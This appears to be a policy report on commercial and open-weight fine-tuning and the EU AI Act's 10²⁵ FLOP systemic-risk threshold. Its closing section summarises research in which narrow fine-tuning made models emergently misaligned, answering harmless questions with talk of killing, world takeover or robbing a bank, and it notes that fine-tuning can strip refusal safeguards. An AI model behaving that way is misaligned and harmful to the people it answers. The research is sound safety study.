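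- On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model.
- On 2 July 2026 it stopped accepting them from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from everyone else.

OpenAI is also shutting down the base models. It scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and by mid-November its list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included either. Since o4-mini was the only model that customers could train with reinforcement learning, they presumably can no longer use that method on OpenAI's own platform. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will shut down on 14 January 2027, so a customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have eight days to use it.

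The gap between the newest model OpenAI sells and the newest one it lets customers fine-tune has grown. When GPT-5 appeared, GPT-4.1 was four months old and one generation behind. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol to customers who still used GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 was 19 months old and two generations behind.

### When the base model goes

When a host retires a base model, customers lose the versions they fine-tuned from it because they never held the weights. They keep their examples and graders, which they can use to train another model.

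OpenAI now retires fine-tuned models on the same day as their base model, but it used to let customers keep them longer. When it announced the retirement of a GPT-3.5 version in November 2023, it let customers keep the fine-tuned models they had built on it. In October 2024, it stopped new training on two older base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, but planned to keep their fine-tuned versions running until October 2026.

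In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), one customer asked whether the money spent on training GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted. Another replied that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet and that they could expect six months' notice. OpenAI gave three months' notice, announcing the January shutdown date on 14 October. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and OpenAI gives no reason there for the shorter period.

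OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for GPT-4.1 but documents no fine-tuning for it. Customers would have to use prompts to get the same behaviour from a newer model, which may work for tone and layout but is less certain to work for a narrow classification task that depended on training. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but doesn't say whether that includes fine-tuned versions.

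### GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud platform for AI. On 22 May 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page listed o4-mini as generally available for this kind of training and GPT-5 as a private preview. Eight days later, Microsoft (2026) announced that GPT-5 had moved to "gated" general availability. Customers still need approval, but approved customers get the compliance and service guarantees that companies usually want before relying on a product. The announcement doesn't include the criteria for approval or the number of customers.

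OpenAI had begun closing its own fine-tuning service only three weeks earlier. In the same month that it turned away new customers, its partner made it easier to train a stronger OpenAI model than OpenAI's own platform had ever publicly offered. Whatever its reasons for closing the service, OpenAI still let some outsiders train GPT-5. These approved customers depend on both companies, which adds to the legal uncertainty about who counts as the modifier.

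GPT-5 was almost ten months old by then. Microsoft's announcement included sample code for GPT-5.4, so at least one newer version was already on sale. The two models belong to the same generation but were released about seven months apart, judging by the March 2026 date on OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model. The gap between the newest model customers can fine-tune and the newest on sale has probably widened since, unless Microsoft has opened a newer one to fine-tuning.

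It's hard to tell how long the offer will last. OpenAI has given notice that it will shut down GPT-5 on its own API on 11 December 2026, but the notice doesn't cover Microsoft's cloud. The history of o4-mini suggests that the offer may not last long. On 16 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) extended cheaper training of o4-mini to customers in more than 13 regions, and six days later OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

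Product announcements can also lead customers to expect fine-tuning that developers don't go on to offer. When GPT-5 came out, Microsoft's *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry* called the smallest version, GPT-5-nano, "the ideal target for fine‑tuning". Ten months later, neither OpenAI's fine-tuning guides nor Microsoft's list of models for reinforcement fine-tuning included GPT-5-nano.

Microsoft also develops its own models. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, was in private preview on Foundry, and that the company considered it equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a coding benchmark. A private preview limits who can use the model, but doesn't show whether those users may fine-tune it.

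### Google's Flash models

Google is moving in the opposite direction to OpenAI, though with its smaller models. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a hosted fine-tuning service with a choice of adapter sizes. Google also documents preference tuning.

For a while customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Google's larger models. In April 2026, when Google planned to shut it down that June, a customer running a commercial service on a fine-tuned version wrote in the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* that they could find no Gemini 3 model to move to. In June, a customer with a job-interview product asked in *Allowlist request* for permission to tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because only the 2.5 models appeared in the menu.

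Google later postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 17 October 2026, according to another customer's post, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*. On 19 October, it made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite. It announced this in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), and added Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Customers can run the training on servers in the EU. Reinforcement fine-tuning has been available in preview through Google's web console since September, with rewards from the customer's own code or from another model.

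The wait for fine-tuning is getting shorter. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page gives a release date of 19 May 2026, and fine-tuning of that model became generally available exactly five months later. Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 2 September, and fine-tuning followed eleven weeks later.

Google has not extended fine-tuning to Gemini 4. Between 13 October and 18 November, Google Cloud made four Gemini 4 models generally available, called Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. It described their features in detail, including file formats and pricing, but did not mention fine-tuning. This may only be a delay like the earlier ones. But Google has not announced general availability of fine-tuning for any Pro model from the Gemini 3 generation either, so it may have decided not to offer fine-tuning for its larger models.

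Gemini 3.8 Flash came out only six weeks before Argon, the first Gemini 4 model on general sale, but the gap between them is larger than the dates suggest, because Google builds its Flash models for speed and low cost and describes Argon as its frontier model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last Pro model that customers could demonstrably fine-tune, is two generations behind Gemini 4. A recent Flash model may still be more capable than an old Pro model, so it isn't clear that Google's customers have lost much.

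### Other developers' models on these clouds

Google and Microsoft also resell models from their competitors. By November 2026, Google's cloud offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, xAI's Grok 4.7 and three of Meta's Muse models, but Google announced fine-tuning only for Gemini during those months. Anthropic, xAI and Meta may still offer fine-tuning directly or through other clouds such as Amazon's.

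Customers can also fine-tune several open models on Microsoft's cloud, including Ministral-3B from Mistral, Bertuzzi's example from 2024. CoStar, the company behind the American property site Homes.com, chose Ministral-3B to run home searches because it was cheaper and faster than a frontier model. If the name reflects its size, the model has about three billion parameters, and Mistral would have had to train it on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. CoStar's choice suggests there is demand for fine-tuning, but for a kind of model that the systemic-risk duties were never likely to cover.

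### Which of these models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP

OpenAI and Google don't publish the training compute of the models they let customers fine-tune, so whether any of them exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is a guess based on each model's place in its developer's range. By the rule of thumb, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP if it has more than about 83 billion active parameters. With 40 trillion tokens, about 42 billion would be enough.

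GPT-5 is the most likely to exceed the threshold. It was the main model of its generation, with smaller mini and nano versions, and it is a reasoning model, so reinforcement learning probably added a good deal of compute on top of pre-training. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also had smaller versions and probably exceed the threshold too, but this is less certain. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and the Flash Lite models are more likely to be below it. o4-mini is harder to place because it is a small model trained with reinforcement learning.

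Gemini 3.8 Flash could be above or below the compute threshold. It is presumably much smaller than Google's largest models, but it is also recent, and training a small model on far more text can take as much compute as training a larger one. If Google trained it partly on the outputs of a larger Gemini model, the compute used to train the larger model would not count towards Flash's total.

Once OpenAI's service closes in January 2027, Gemini 3.8 Flash will be the strongest closed model from these three companies that customers are known to be able to fine-tune without special approval. Its compute is unpublished, but if it is below 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission hasn't designated the model, those customers may not be modifying a systemic-risk model.

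GPT-4.1 was on the market before 2 August 2025, so OpenAI has until August 2027 to make it comply with the Act. The company will have removed the model from its own API more than six months before that deadline. GPT-5's version date is 7 August 2025, five days too late for the same grace period.

### How heavy a hosted job can be

An ordinary hosted fine-tuning job uses very little compute, even when the base model is in the systemic-risk class. OpenAI accepted as few as ten examples for supervised fine-tuning and suggested starting with 50. Google recommends at least 100 to 500. For reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI capped each file at 50,000 training examples.

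Suppose a customer could use all 50,000 on the hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, which took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The service writes ten drafts for each example, each 5,000 tokens long, and trains on all of them. That makes 2.5 billion tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to write, on top of the usual six for training, so one pass uses:

8 × 100 billion × 2.5 billion = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP

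The one-third line for this model is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2,000 times as much.

Customers can train in several rounds. OpenAI accepted an already fine-tuned model as the starting point for a new job, and Google offers "continuous tuning" for Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a customer would need about 2,000 passes of that size to reach the line, and the cost would probably make them stop long before then. OpenAI once charged $30 per million tokens to fine-tune davinci, the most expensive of its GPT-3 models. At that price, the nearly 7 trillion tokens needed to pass the line by supervised training would cost about $200 million. Microsoft pauses a reinforcement job when it has cost $5,000. The customer can resume it with no further limit, but the pause gives an idea of the size of job that Microsoft expects.

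The developer can also refuse to run a fine-tuned model. OpenAI automatically screened the training files used for reinforcement fine-tuning. It tested finished models in 13 categories, including violence, propaganda and advice on illegal acts, and blocked any model that failed too many tests in any one category. A customer with a large budget and an unusual purpose would therefore still need the developer's cooperation.

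### Programmes for selected customers

A modification using close to one third of the original compute would almost certainly require a negotiated programme. OpenAI offered one in the post that gave the figures for self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI said its experts and researchers would work with customers to build custom models trained on new knowledge from a particular field, which suggests heavier training than a few hundred examples of style.

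OpenAI's withdrawal notices of May 2026 cover the self-serve service and don't mention custom models, so they don't show whether the custom model programme still exists. The clearest current sign that selected customers can train a stronger model than the public can is GPT-5 fine-tuning on Microsoft's cloud, which requires approval. But this is a standard service, and nothing in Microsoft's announcement suggests that customers can train on trillions of tokens.

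Some developers give selected customers a special version of a model instead of letting them train one. Google trained Gemini 3.8 Flash further for cybersecurity and sells the result, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, only to approved customers. It offers cyber versions of its Gemini 4 models in a similar way, through its Fairwind Program. Anthropic lifts some default restrictions on Claude Opus 5 and three other models for organisations whose defensive security work it has verified, according to Google Cloud, which added that programme in September. These customers don't change any weights themselves, so there is no downstream modifier.

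Public documentation doesn't rule out larger private deals. A developer could let a bank, a defence ministry or another AI company train its newest model for months without disclosing the arrangement, and the contract might well forbid the customer to talk about it. Developers also tend to give a few customers access to a service before opening it more widely. Accordance was using reinforcement fine-tuning before OpenAI sold it, and Microsoft had GPT-5 in private preview before it invited applications. A few customers may already be training GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models on terms that OpenAI and Google haven't published.

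## Which downloadable models reach the systemic-risk class

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without asking the developer, so the remaining question is which open-weight models belong to the systemic-risk class. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the compute threshold, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, very probably is too. DeepSeek V4 Pro is so close to the threshold that its developer's published figures don't show which side it is on. Estimating compute takes two inputs, and for several other leading models one of them, the number of training tokens, is missing.

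| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Licence | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 Community License | July 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 5.1 billion | Not confirmed | About 3.7 × 10²⁴, from chip hours | Apache 2.0 | August 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion for K2, then about 15 trillion | About 5.9 × 10²⁴ before post-training | Modified MIT | January 2026 |
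| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training | MIT | April 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 104 billion | Not confirmed | Above 10²⁵ with more than 16 trillion tokens | Kimi K3 License | July 2026 |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | August 2026 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 42 billion | Not confirmed | Above 10²⁵ with more than 40 trillion tokens | Not confirmed | September 2026 |
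| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 40 billion | Not confirmed | Above 10²⁵ with more than 42 trillion tokens | Not confirmed | By September 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | Not confirmed | Above 10²⁵ with more than 32 trillion tokens | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | 29 October 2026 |

### Llama 3.1 405B and other models from 2024

Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest case. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

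6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure and rates it as high-precision. Even if the figure were off by 30 per cent, the most the Commission allows, the model would still be far above 10²⁵.

Epoch searched recent releases, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found 33 models that it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Its list stops around mid-2025. Besides Llama, it includes at least three models with downloadable weights: Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B at 1.8 × 10²⁵, Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok-2 at 3.0 × 10²⁵. The Mistral figure is less certain because Epoch inferred it partly from benchmark scores. All four models came out in 2024, although xAI did not publish Grok-2's weights until August 2025.

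The one-third criterion makes it very expensive to become a provider by modifying Llama 3.1 405B. The modification would have to use about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train the original. That is more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro from scratch, and the result would be a version of a two-year-old model.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, just below the line

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek gives both of the numbers an estimate needs. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

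6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is 3 per cent short of the threshold. With the Commission's margin of error, the true figure could be between 6.8 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The calculation also leaves out the compute DeepSeek used after pre-training, although the threshold applies to cumulative compute.

In post-training, DeepSeek first trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert started from the pre-trained model, learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then distilled the experts into a single model, which generated its own answers and learned to match the probabilities that the experts gave to each token.

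The European Commission's counting rules probably exclude some of this work. Providers may leave out the compute used to train a parent model for distillation, even if they are distilling into that same model. DeepSeek could argue that its experts were parent models and that their reinforcement learning therefore doesn't count. But the general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and an official might well object to leaving out a stage that DeepSeek designed to produce them. The final model's own training counts either way, and the compute it used to write answers for that training seems to count too.

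V4 Pro would need little training beyond pre-training to close the gap. At eight operations per active parameter for each token, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP after writing and learning from about 760 billion tokens, only about 2 per cent of the number DeepSeek used in pre-training.

Synthetic data could have the same effect. If a private model of the same size had generated a tenth of the 33 trillion pre-training tokens, that would have taken 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to push the total just over the threshold. Any text that DeepSeek generated and discarded would add more. None of this would count if the synthetic text was publicly available. DeepSeek used four-bit numbers for part of its post-training to save memory and computation, but this doesn't lower the total, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

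The total may also have grown since the first release. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists a preview of V4 Pro dated 24 April 2026 and an official version dated 13 August. The Commission treats a provider's later development as part of the same model, so any training DeepSeek did between the two releases counts toward the total.

V4 Pro is therefore more likely to be above the threshold than the pre-training figure suggests, but only DeepSeek can calculate the total training compute. A company that wants to modify the model heavily may not need to know that total. To meet the one-third criterion, it would have to use at least 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train the model on about 11 trillion tokens. Under the Commission's annex, the compute used to produce existing weights counts towards any model built on them, so the new provider's model would seem to have a cumulative total of about 1.3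 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law would then presume that the modified model poses systemic risk, even if the original was just below the threshold.

### Models without a published token count

Moonshot's K3 is the strongest candidate for the systemic-risk class among current downloadable models. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the company's technical report, gives 104.2 billion active parameters but no token count. A model of that size passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after training on 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it trained a smaller predecessor on 15.5 trillion. If it used the same number for K3, pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reinforcement learning would probably have pushed the total past the threshold. If it used as many tokens as DeepSeek, pre-training would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

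K2.5 came between the two and is probably below the threshold. Moonshot made it by training K2 on roughly another 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) presents joint training on text and images as one of the main advances. Both runs count because the annex includes the compute behind the original weights, and together they used about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second run was nearly as large as the first, so modifications on this scale are technically feasible. Another company doing the same training would have used almost three times the compute needed to meet the one-third criterion, but the criterion doesn't apply to Moonshot because it is the original provider.

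For gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models from August 2025, there is a figure for chip use. OpenAI reported about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commission's annex has a worked example for the same chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation. With those values:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.5 = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

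Even if the chips had run at that peak speed throughout, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁴, so gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly below the threshold. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become, which can't be determined from the size of its training run.

Mistral Large 4 is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* gives its active-parameter count as 49 to 52 billion, and the model card gives about 52 billion. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, reports that Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and Mistral achieved 40 per cent of that, the cluster would need about a month to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral could easily have trained for longer, but the number of chips doesn't show that it did.

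Lautier also mentions three weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview on 6 October and the release of the weights. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently because they spend much of the time generating answers. At 15 per cent utilisation, three weeks on the whole cluster would add 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. Mistral would then have needed only about 24 trillion tokens of pre-training to cross the threshold, instead of 32 trillion. This estimate may be too high because it assumes that all the chips were working on this one task.

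GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro have fewer active parameters, so their developers would have needed about 40 trillion tokens to cross the systemic-risk threshold in pre-training. That is more than DeepSeek used but not implausibly many, so either model could be above or below the threshold.

When developers publish neither token counts nor chip hours, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, so the estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the threshold. Benchmark scores are therefore little help in classifying models as close to the threshold as V4 Pro.

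### More capability from less compute

V4 Pro used about a quarter as much compute before post-training as Llama 3.1 405B, yet it is far more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives it 52 points on an index that combines several benchmarks. A year earlier, the best open-weight model scored 22.

Much of the saving comes from a sparse design called mixture of experts. Each layer has many small blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one large block, and a router picks a few experts for each token. These experts are parts of one network, unlike the separate expert models that DeepSeek trained for different fields. In K3, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more process every token. The model stores what it has learned in 2.8 trillion parameters but uses under 4 per cent of them for each token.

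The threshold counts training operations. A sparse model needs fewer of them because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but it still benefits from its total size. If V4 Pro used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token, pre-training would have taken 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 32 times the threshold.

Developers also train on much more text for each active parameter. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per active parameter and V4 Pro on about 670. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, this ratio grew about threefold a year in open-weight models between 2022 and 2025. Better architecture also helps. Moonshot claims that K3's design is 2.5 times as efficient in pre-training as K2's.

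The savings continue with each release. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 16 billion active parameters, a third as many as V4 Pro, and scored 39 on a later version of the Artificial Analysis index, against 36 for the August version of V4 Pro. A model of that size would need 104 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold may therefore miss models that are more capable than some it covers.

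Sparse models still need memory for all their weights, which limits who can fine-tune them. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 takes about 610 gigabytes, and Mistral recommends four data-centre chips just to run it. Training all of its weights would take many more.

### Whether a model a few months behind is among the most advanced

A model can also enter the class on its capabilities alone, and its provider has the systemic-risk duties as soon as it does. But an original developer must notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold. The developer of a very capable model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have these duties without having to notify the Commission.

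Epoch reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag as the time open models take to match closed models' scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. The average gap in scores was 8 points. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at about three months. DeepSeek similarly estimates that its V4 Pro model trails the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months.

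In April 2026, the three leading open-weight models were six to eight points behind the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis index, but that average can hide weaknesses. On a test of research-level physics, they scored between 4 and 12 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 27 per cent. Open models are also further behind in cybersecurity, one of the main systemic risks. In October, Epoch estimated that lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

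*Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls and cybersecurity, compares K3 with other models in more detail. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which requires models to turn recent software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The previous best open-weight model scored 24 per cent, and the best closed models scored well above K3. In a simulated attack with many steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest of them completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results measure capability rather than what ordinary customers can get the models to do.

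Comparisons with the safeguards on can rank models very differently. On Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 56 and GPT-6 Astra 33, but Astra refused some of the tasks and scored zero on one of the three tests. A regulator using that ranking would conclude that the open model was more capable. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class, so it would make little sense to let refusals lower the standard for "most advanced".

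Read strictly, the definition excludes a model that is four months behind, because its capabilities don't match those recorded in the best models available. The Commission's slightly looser test is whether a model is "amongst the most advanced models" at the time of notification, which suggests that more than the top few can qualify. K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index around its release, according to arxiviq, so it could reasonably qualify. GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro have since scored slightly higher than K3. The guidelines don't specify how many models can qualify or how many months behind the best they can be.

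Moonshot could use the same ambiguity to contest the presumption for K3. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and K3's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is small next to the 4.6 × 10²⁶ that Epoch estimates for Grok-3, a closed model from early 2025. K3's benchmark results would be harder to discount. For Llama 3.1 405B, the high compute would be harder to discount than the capabilities, which many newer models have surpassed.

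A relative standard can also miss dangerous open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A model can thus be dangerous while months behind the frontier, and if closed models improve quickly enough, it may never count as one of the most advanced. The Commission could still designate such a model, because it can also consider impact. Annex XIII of the Act presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That number is easy to check for a hosted service, but people who download weights don't have to register.

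The Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any open-weight model below the compute threshold as a systemic-risk model. The Act requires it to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, so any designation should eventually appear there. Outsiders can't tell whether even Mistral Large 4, the most prominent European model, is in this class. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* found nothing in the company's documents about how Mistral classifies the model under the Act.

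### What the licences allow

All the licences whose terms are known allow some modification, but they differ in what people may do with the result. DeepSeek released V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change, sell or host the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, which is almost as permissive. Moonshot modified the MIT licence for K2.5, mainly to require very large commercial products to display the model's name.

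The newest and largest models have more licence conditions. Moonshot AI wrote a separate licence for Kimi K3. The company's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes the weights as openly available for research, deployment and further innovation. Study notes on the release by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, call the licence more restrictive than the MIT and Apache licences on the accompanying software, and mention that it contains thresholds.

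Mistral made a similar change. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) announced Large 3, the company's previous flagship, under Apache 2.0. For Large 4, Mistral wrote a variant of the MIT licence that lets companies train the model further and use it commercially but requires a separate agreement if they offer it to others as a service. The water company could fine-tune Large 4 and use it to answer letters, but it would need an agreement with Mistral before selling other utilities access to the fine-tuned model. This restriction probably also disqualifies the licence as open source under the Act, though that wouldn't change Mistral's duties if the model is in the systemic-risk class.

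Meta's Llama 3.1 licence allows modification and commercial use, but companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released must ask for a separate licence. It doesn't exclude European users. But for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025), which process images as well as text, Meta grants no rights to people living in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. They may still use products that other companies have built on these models, but they have no licence to download and fine-tune the models themselves.

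This exclusion has probably not kept any systemic-risk model from European modifiers. The two Llama 4 models that Meta released each have 17 billion active parameters and would each have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta was also training a much larger version, Llama 4 Behemoth, which Epoch provisionally estimated at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Meta doesn't appear to have released its weights.

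### Who is opening and who is closing

Meta released the clearest example of a downloadable systemic-risk model, but it now keeps its strongest models closed. It replaced its flagship Llama line with Muse, which it offers through its own services and, in preview, through Google's cloud. Meta hasn't stopped releasing open weights altogether, and it released Muse Glimmer as an open-weight model in August 2026. But nothing so far indicates that Glimmer is as capable as the closed Muse models, and its compute can't be estimated without its size or token count.

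OpenAI, by contrast, recently released the weights of a language model, gpt-oss, for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019. But gpt-oss is far smaller than OpenAI's flagship models.

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October, as promised but two days after the intended date given in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. If the model turns out to be above the threshold, Europeans will be able to modify a current systemic-risk model from a European developer, without the exclusion they face from Meta.

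Chinese companies are now the most important suppliers of open-weight models. In April 2026, all ten of the highest-ranked open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index were Chinese. But some Chinese developers withhold the weights of their strongest models. Alibaba released many smaller Qwen models in 2025 but sold the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted service. ByteDance did the same with Doubao-pro, which Epoch estimates took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Z.ai has become more open. In 2024 it withheld the weights of GLM-4-Plus, which took an estimated 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it has since released those of GLM-5.3.

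Moonshot began selling access to K3 through its own services when it announced the model on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). An eleven-day wait is much too short to count as withholding the weights, but together with the stricter licence it suggests that Moonshot wants to earn more from the model before competitors can host it. DeepSeek still releases its flagship, V4 Pro, under the MIT licence. If it stopped doing so with its next model, companies could still modify their copies of V4 Pro.

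## Experiments on what fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting the same weights that fine-tuning later changes. Anyone who fine-tunes the model can therefore weaken its safeguards, intentionally or not. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even common, harmless training data can have this effect. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, so at least one leading open-weight developer accepts the point.

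Closed models have the same weakness if customers can fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore argues that restricting open weights would not address the underlying problem. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) agrees that the weakness affects both kinds of model, but adds that removing safeguards is far cheaper with open weights and that nobody can reverse it once the weights are public.

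### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow task

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, through the company's public service. Their training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also began to answer unrelated questions with talk of killing people and taking over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is the usual term for model behaviour that goes against what people intend.

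The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) puts the original rate at 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and at 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how the model behaved in general.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two control conditions that the team also ran. In one, the answers contained secure code. In the other, they contained insecure code, but the request made clear that it was for teaching. Neither produced the effect. The flaws in the code therefore don't explain the effect on their own. It also seems to matter that the assistant in the training data gives bad code to someone who hasn't asked for it.

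An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, which is different from no longer refusing harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures the two separately.

Betley and colleagues gave the later journal version of their paper a broader title, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, and other researchers have since found the effect well beyond code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on the incorrect answers but not after training on the correct ones. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing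 a bank.

Reinforcement learning produced the same result when the reasoning model o3-mini was rewarded for wrong answers. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be safety training wearing off. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates of about 17 to 35 per cent across several models and subjects, while training on good answers rarely caused any.

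An ordinary customer is unlikely to train a model only on bad answers. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed good and bad answers, and found misalignment when a quarter of the health answers or three quarters of the code was bad. The water company trains on its best staff's replies, so its share of bad answers should be well below either level.

### Why it happens, and in which models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, trained the same models on secure code for comparison, and asked each to complete 240 sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 finished it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

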